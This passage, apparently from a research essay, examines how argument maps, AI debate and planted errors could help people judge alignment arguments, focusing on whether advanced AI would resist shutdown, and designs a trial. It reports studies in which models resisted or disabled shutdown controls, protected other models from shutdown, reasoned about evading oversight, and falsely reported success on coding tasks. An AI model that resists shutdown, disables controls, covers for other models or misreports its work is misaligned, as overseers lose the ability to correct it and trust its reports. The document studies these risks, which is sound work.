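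This experiment also shows that talking to a chatbot is not a reliable way to catch its mistakes. Participants answered 55% of questions correctly on their own and 71% after the conversation, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the chatbot's first answer. The chatbot was an OpenAI model from 2023. Current models would be right more often, which would make accepting their answers a better strategy on most questions but wouldn't help people recognise the wrong ones. None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a map on the same questions.

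### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with a single model, called a consultant, that argues for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 assessed claims about it. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a consultant lowered it slightly, to 60.0%.

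Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a series of experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered little-known science and technology, such as whether "mirror life" raises safety concerns. Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41% to 58%, while those who dealt with a consultant went from 51% to 49%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The final nine-point difference could be due to chance, because the percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people.

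Pooling the judges' answers in a weighted vote after the debate also helped, and the vote was right 65% of the time. Letting judges discuss the question after reading the debate didn't improve accuracy. People who review a map should therefore probably record their verdicts separately before they talk.

In both experiments, the consultant had to argue for a wrong answer about half the time. An ordinary chatbot is wrong much less often, so these results probably overstate how much better a debate is than asking a good model. They still support asking for the strongest objection to a claim before deciding whether to accept it, and a map makes that easy to do.

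### When an explanation can be checked

These mixed results fit the argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) that an explanation helps people make decisions only if it lets them verify the answer. According to the paper, describing how the AI reasoned is not enough, and most tasks don't allow easy verification however good the explanation is. People could check each step in the map of a verbal puzzle against the clues, but when they read an argument for an unfamiliar physics answer, they had little to check it against.

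In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out conditions under which a person can safely accept a claim by checking small parts of it. Suppose a model outputs the claim that a conference schedule meets all twenty of the organiser's requirements. If the schedule breaks one, the organiser has at least a one in twenty chance of catching this by checking a requirement at random, however persuasive the model is. Each passed check adds a little evidence, and the organiser can accept the claim after enough of them.

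This approach requires a claim that is definitely true or false, checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, and a person who carries them out reliably. More checks aren't always better, because a true claim can fail one by mistake, and this procedure rejects a claim after a single failure. If each round of checking has a 95% chance of going right, a true claim survives ten rounds only about 60% of the time.

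Some parts of a map meet these conditions. For example, a program can check its quotations and whether its probabilities are consistent. But there is no such check for the premise that trained goals resemble a random draw, or for the verdict that an objection to that premise is strong. Checking boxes at random can't reveal a missing premise either.

People can misjudge an argument when it is broken into small pieces. Zhang and colleagues describe 2020 experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Maps may have the same problem, because they also let people judge each argument unit separately.

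### Why review could miss serious errors

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no model was trying to deceive anyone. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Some important research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed.
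2. Training models for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.
3. Models make mistakes that don't resemble human mistakes.
4. Models that share training data and methods tend to make the same mistakes.

One such task is deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model implies about a future system. Experts might disagree about this, but Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about errors that people share. Their example is nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Researchers can't safely correct mistakes about alignment in the same way, because the experiment that exposes the mistake might be the deployment of a dangerous system.

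The experiments on explanations give some indirect support to the premise about approval. In Palod and colleagues' study, people said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72% of the two-sided ones, although they accepted fewer wrong answers with the two-sided arguments. In Wang and colleagues' study, people were less satisfied with the map on the puzzles where it helped them most. Training a model on such ratings could teach it to leave out objections and write prose instead of drawing maps. This is a prediction, since neither study trained a model this way.

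The evidence for unfamiliar mistakes is thinner. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI doing safety research that tests whether a model is scheming but puts the test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to look for it. Bowkis and colleagues also cite real failures, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting success on 29% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but they concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. People noticed the failures cited, so these cases can't show how many errors go unnoticed.

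An experiment by Carro and colleagues gives some support to the premise about shared training. They had panels of seven judge models discuss debates that the judges had just read. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion lowered accuracy from 51% to 48%. Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

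Human researchers share assumptions too, so the argument depends on AI errors being harder to catch than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect this but do not measure it. They suggest testing it on problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't, so that the experts' answers would show what the non-experts had missed.

### A map made by one family of models

Suppose copies of one model do every job on a map of the shutdown argument. One copy draws the map from the usual version of the argument and leaves out the premise that trained goals resemble a random draw. A second looks for objections, but objects only to premises on the map. A third rates the top inference as convincing, probably for the same reason that the first left out the premise. The judge model may also overrate fluent but weak objections, as some judge models did on LMCA, so the map can look as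 if it has survived serious criticism.

A human reviewer might count the drawing, the attack and the grade as three separate checks, but if all three share a blind spot, they are closer to one check. GroundWork's rule that a person must accept every change lets the reviewer reject bad suggestions, but it wouldn't fix this problem, because the reviewer can't accept a good suggestion that no model has made. A reviewer who thinks about how training selects goals may still notice the gap, which is a reason to write down some hidden premises before looking at the machine's map.

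### Mixing models

One remedy is to use models from different companies. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The systems missed partly different errors, so adding a second one was often worthwhile even if it was worse overall.

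All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is bad news for argument maps, because a hidden premise is also an omission. Litvak didn't count false alarms. Pooling the output of several models would also pool their false alarms, and somebody would have to read them all.

Carro and colleagues also found that variety helped. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven judge models from 58% to 64%, and judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer less often when they were right than when they were wrong. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so mixing models may not explain all of the benefit. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so if most published versions of the shutdown argument leave out a premise, all the models may leave it out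 too.

### Checking by hand

People can also check a sample of the map, which is likely to catch common errors but usually misses rare ones. If 15 of a map's 300 boxes are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 94% chance of including at least one of them. If only one box is wrong, the chance is 17%, and the chance of catching the error is about 8% if the reviewer would notice it only half the time. It therefore makes sense to check every premise that could change the verdict and sample the rest.

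People also have to make the checks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that links to sources can reduce overreliance on AI, but that few people inspect the evidence behind them. GroundWork's links would have the same weakness if users treated a link as proof in itself. Checking can also mislead people. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

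Expertise probably matters more than effort. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. But when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both. Most participants in these studies were not experts in what they were judging. Alignment researchers may do better on arguments they know well, at least while they still judge those arguments better than the models do.

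### Planting errors

Planted errors can measure how well a review process works. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, whose organisers used a language model in a multi-stage process to review papers. This process caught significantly more of the errors inserted into published papers than the same kind of model did alone. A survey with 5,834 responses found that people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The planted errors are better evidence than the survey, because Bowkis and colleagues think approval could mislead people.

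The same method can estimate how many errors remain in a map. Suppose someone plants ten errors, and reviewers find six of them along with three real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 60% of the real errors, so there were about five in total and about two remain. But real errors are probably harder to find, since a model trained for approval may have learned to avoid the obvious ones, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

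Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder version, in which one team has a model hide errors in a collection of research and another team tries to find them with AI help. A model trying to fool reviewers may come up with errors that people wouldn't think to plant. It would still be worth planting simple omissions on a map, by deleting a premise and every objection to it, because the seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all of this kind.

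## Running the procedure on one alignment question and measuring the result

Running the whole procedure on the shutdown argument would take a small team roughly 30 to 45 hours. It would probably single out the premise that trained goals resemble a random draw from all possible goals, and recent experiments bear on part of that premise. Finding out whether the map had helped anyone would take far more work, because a trial able to detect a modest benefit needs about 300 experts, which may be more than the field can supply.

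### A hypothetical run

Two researchers who disagree about the shutdown argument would do most of the human work, and a third person would organise it. The hours are guesses, except the rating hours, which are based on the 5–15 minutes per objection that Cooper and colleagues report.

| Step, and who does it | Product | Stop when | Sign of failure | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question (both researchers, separately and then together) | Agreed wording, and private lists of hidden premises, cruxes and probabilities | Both classify the same test cases as resistance | They agree on the wording but not on the cases | 4 |
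| 2. Draft the map (a language model, checked by the organiser) | A map with a quotation behind every box | Every sentence of the essay is in a box or deliberately left out | The map stays the same when the organiser deletes a premise from the essay | 3 |
| 3. Look for gaps (both researchers, and models from two companies) | Hidden premises and ambiguous words | A round produces nothing that either researcher accepts, or after three rounds | The researchers miss an omission that the organiser planted | 6 |
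| 4. Collect and rate objections (models write and filter, researchers rate) | Rated objections, each attached to a box | New objections repeat old ones | Good objections turn up among the rejects | 8–25 |
| 5. Find the cruxes (researchers give probabilities, software recalculates) | A short list of premises that could change a verdict | Two ways of combining the arguments give the same list | A researcher gives up a "crux" and keeps the same verdict | 4 |
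| 6. Divide each crux (both researchers) | Experiments to run and questions to argue about | Each researcher has said which results would change their mind | Both sides claim the same result as support | 4 |

The test cases in step 1 matter because researchers use "resist" differently. The nonprofit Palisade Research ran an experiment in which a model learned that it was about to be shut down, and counted only successful sabotage as resistance. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which followed up that experiment in July 2025, counted anything except immediate compliance as resistance. A model that looked through its files and then complied would be resisting only by DeepMind's standard.

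Like planted errors, the private lists can give a rough idea of how much everyone has missed. If the researchers wrote down five hidden premises, and the models found three of those and three others, there are probably at least ten in all, and the researchers and models have found eight between them.

### Which objections to rate by hand

Rating 200 objections by hand would take one person about 17 to 50 hours. Two judge models can rate them all first, so the researchers can focus on the objections where a wrong rating would do the most harm.

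| Objections | Ratings by hand |
|---|---|
| A random sample, rated before anyone sees the judges' scores | 20 |
| Those that attack a possible crux, or that the judges disagree about most | 40 |
| A random sample of those that both judges rejected | 20 |
| A second opinion on the most important ones | 20 |

These 100 ratings would take 8 to 25 hours. The first sample shows whether the judges' cutoff is in the right place. Disagreements between judges are a good way to find hard cases, and Cooper and colleagues used them to choose some of the objections in their dataset. Rating all the objections to one box in a row saves time because the rater has to understand the box only once.

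A random sample of the rejected objections can miss rare mistakes. If 15 of 120 rejected objections were good, a sample of 20 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. If only four were good, that chance would rise to about 50%.

### Dividing the crux

If step 5 picks out the premise about a random draw, the researchers can split it into questions of two kinds.

| Experiments can inform | Arguments have to settle |
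|---|---|
| Do models avoid shutdown only when it interferes with a task someone gave them? | Is pursuing an assigned task the same as having a goal? |
| Does more training make such behaviour more common? | Which goals count as possible, and how likely is each? |
| Do models from different developers behave differently? | What can today's models show about much more capable ones? |

Most shutdown experiments give the model a task, so they mainly show how it pursues a goal that a person chose. In Google DeepMind's version of the Palisade test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was partway through a set of maths problems when it was told that asking for the next one would shut it down. It allowed the shutdown at once in 7% of runs. With advance instructions to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When the instructions added that this took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 runs, even if they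 also said that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had handed in its answers. The model seems to have been trying to finish its maths rather than pursuing a separate goal of survival. However, Palisade's own clarified instructions did not eliminate resistance, and Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

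In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten newer models seven realistic computer tasks, two of which involved an approaching shutdown. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, such as disabling the shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official route raised shortcut use from 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task. This supports the idea that models do what is useful for their goals, but users supplied those goals, so it is not evidence about the goals that training produces.

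The differences between models are more relevant to the crux. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. If training picked goals at random and nearly every goal led to resistance, we might expect all the models to resist often. But short tasks give a model little opportunity to act on a long-term goal, so the low rates don't show that the models lack such goals.

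In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. They gave 16 successive versions the same 76 prompts and used a judge model to detect reasoning that favoured actions such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. Such reasoning appeared in 25% of answers after training on examples, and in 38% after training on which of two answers people prefer. It peaked at 46% early in the next stage, which rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, and fell to 12% by the end.

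Training therefore seems to raise or lower the rate of this behaviour rather than leave it to chance. The exact percentages are uncertain, because a second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens (about 750 words). If later versions reasoned for longer, the judge may have seen fewer finished answers, which could explain part of the fall.

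One result is harder to attribute to the assigned task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Berkeley study in which models acted to save another model from shutdown, although their instructions didn't mention protecting it. They had only read documents that described their relationship with it. They may have picked this behavior up in training, but it resembles human loyalty more than a random goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more generally that a language model's values come mostly from the people whose texts it learned from. That would refute the premise about a random draw, but it wouldn't necessarily weaken the conclusion, since people also resist being killed.

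None of this evidence is strong. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use.

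### What stays conceptual

Better experiments would still leave "possible goals" undefined. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) covers only goals that fit everything the system did in training. Its example is an agent that learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour, and the difference shows only when somebody moves the coin. Similarly, if a system accepted every shutdown in training, its goal can't be one that would have made it resist in those situations, but it could be one that would make it resist in new ones. Someone might reject the premise that a system's goal is drawn from all possible goals but accept that it is drawn from this smaller set, so the map should list the two as separate premises.

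"Random" is also ambiguous. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a random goal represents ignorance, so no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent wants. But this doesn't settle how many outcomes the agent would be happy with, which can determine what it does. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent can do one of two things:

- Rule out one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely.
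- Raise one outcome to 50%, which leaves the others at about 17% each.

An agent that is happy with anything except one outcome will rule that one out. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second option, because it gives that outcome a 50% chance instead of 33%. So anyone who says that goals resemble a random draw has to say which distribution they are drawn from, and we can't work that out from ignorance alone. The paper gives no argument that the goals of real systems are anything like random.

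*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by arguing that human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. This argument needs no assumption about how likely each goal is, but the paper concedes that it gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it can't be used to predict what an agent will do.

People can also agree on an experimental result and disagree about what it means. One reader of the Google DeepMind results thought that Gemini had noticed that avoiding shutdown was useful but cared more about explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that reasoning "this task will fail if I'm shut down" is different from having a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the test was no evidence of the general tendency. The reader answered that both involve the same reasoning, which a more capable system would apply to more tasks. Repeating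 the test wouldn't resolve this disagreement. A better test might give models long-running projects of their own, but the reader and the researcher would have to agree beforehand on what each result would show.

### A fair trial

To find out whether the map helps, the organisers could randomly assign experts to three groups, with a similar mix of initial views in each. Everyone would get the same readings and four hours. One group would also get the finished map, another would get a chatbot based on the strongest model used to build the map, and the third would get only the readings. If the map group does better than the readings-only group but no better than the chatbot group, the map probably isn't worth building.

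The map took many hours to make, so any advantage might come from its contents rather than from the diagram. That is fine for a test of the whole procedure, but to test the diagram itself, the organisers would need another group that gets the same contents as an outline.

Each mark of progress needs its own measure, chosen before the trial starts.

| Mark of progress | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
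| A crux located | Name the premise that matters most, and give a verdict for the case where it is true and the case where it is false | How far the verdict moves when belief in that premise changes |
| A sound new objection or distinction | Write one that is in neither the readings nor the map | Overall rating from blind raters |
| A sub-question settled | Answer ten sub-questions whose answers the organisers can prove | Correct answers with valid reasons |
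| Judgement improved | Find planted errors in an unfamiliar argument, without the map or chatbot | Errors found, minus false alarms |

The first measure needs a follow-up, because people can be wrong about their own cruxes. Suppose someone gives the random-draw premise an 80% chance of being true, and puts the chance that advanced AI will resist shutdown at 90% if the premise is true and 40% if it isn't. Their verdict on whether advanced AI will resist shutdown should then be 80%. The organisers show them a new argument against the premise. If the argument lowers their belief in the premise to 50%, their verdict should fall to 65%. If their verdict stays at 80% instead, the premise was not really a crux for them.

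Blind rating is difficult when some objections come from a chatbot. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who had debated an AI recognised it as one about three times in four. The organisers could have every objection reworded in the same plain style and let the objection's author check the new version. They should also ask the raters to guess which group each objection came from. If the guesses are right much more than a third of the time, the rating wasn't blind. With two raters for each of 300 objections, this would take 50 to 150 hours.

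Two months later, everyone should retake the final test with new arguments and give another verdict on shutdown. The retest shows whether the benefit lasts, but a lasting change of mind is not progress in itself. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which conversations with a chatbot durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, but a chatbot that argued for a mistaken view might also have a lasting effect.

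Counting changed verdicts could also miss real progress. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the closest earlier attempt, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together for eight weeks in 2023. The median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Yet each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and together they found cruxes. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done research with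 their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. One said the work had shown when each side's intuition holds, which is useful even if neither side gave up its theory.

### How many experts it would take

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. To compare two groups, they need about 15.7 people in each, divided by the square of the effect size:

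- For an effect of 0.4, 15.7 ÷ 0.16 is 98, so about 100 people in each group.
- For an effect of 0.8, 15.7 ÷ 0.64 is 25, so about 25 people in each group.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests 0.4 as a first estimate of the smallest effect worth looking for in psychology. That seems more realistic here than 0.8, because the Princeton seminar had an effect of 0.71 after twelve weeks of intensive teaching, and four hours with a map will probably do less. To detect an effect of 0.4, the trial needs about 300 people. If the organisers treat all four measures as equally important, they need a stricter significance threshold to limit false positives, which raises the number to about 140 in each group. They can avoid this by choosing one main measure beforehand.

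Few experts work on conceptual questions in alignment, and fewer could spare the time for a trial, but a trial with only 25 people in each group would be a poor substitute for a larger one. If the true effect size were 0.4, the small trial would have less than a 30% chance of detecting it. Any trial that did detect it would overestimate it, because the observed effect would have to exceed about 0.57 to be statistically significant. Brysbaert considers small pilots nearly useless for estimating effects. Among studies of whether older adults know more words than younger ones, those with about 20 participants could be expected to give effect sizes anywhere from −1.5 to 2.5.

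The study would need fewer experts if each worked on two questions, one with a map and one with a chatbot, in random order. Brysbaert's figure for this design is 52 people, although the effect size of 0.4 is then relative to how much the difference between the two conditions varies from person to person. But someone who uses the map first may keep looking for hidden premises with the chatbot, which would make the map look less useful than it is. The organisers could also recruit philosophers and machine-learning researchers from outside alignment, but the result might not apply to people who already know the arguments well.

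### Whose conclusions count

The trial depends on human raters, so a good score means that an objection meets human standards. Whether that is enough depends on what AI philosophy is for. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that advanced AIs will have to apply human concepts such as honesty and manipulation to cases unlike any that people have faced, and that they should do so in ways people would endorse on reflection. This requires both ability and disposition. Carlsmith calls such philosophy "human-like" rather than "correct" because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, there may be no single right way to extend our moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, but people may still care that an AI extends them as they would.

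The shutdown question has parts of both kinds. Whether advanced systems will disable their off switches is a factual question, even if nobody can check it yet. Carlsmith thinks even alien species would plausibly reach similar methods for judging the safety of a new technology. On the factual part, human approval is only a stand-in for the truth, and raters may reject a correct objection, so the organisers should keep every objection and rate it again when better evidence arrives.

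Whether a system "resists" when it asks its operators to reconsider depends on how people want to use the word. Here success does mean that people accept the answer on reflection, which a rating from the same afternoon can't show. The retest should check whether they still accept it after two months and after reading the best case against it. Carlsmith notes that different people might reach different conclusions on reflection, so the results should show the spread of answers as well as the average.

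Even a considered answer may depend on how the map presents the question. Carlsmith imagines an AI that can't find out what people want just by asking, because it knows their answer will depend on how it explains the choice. To test for this effect, the organisers could show half the map group the case for expecting resistance first, and the other half the case against first. If the order still makes the two halves disagree at the retest, neither answer is a good guide to what people would conclude on reflection, and the trial shouldn't count the result as a success.
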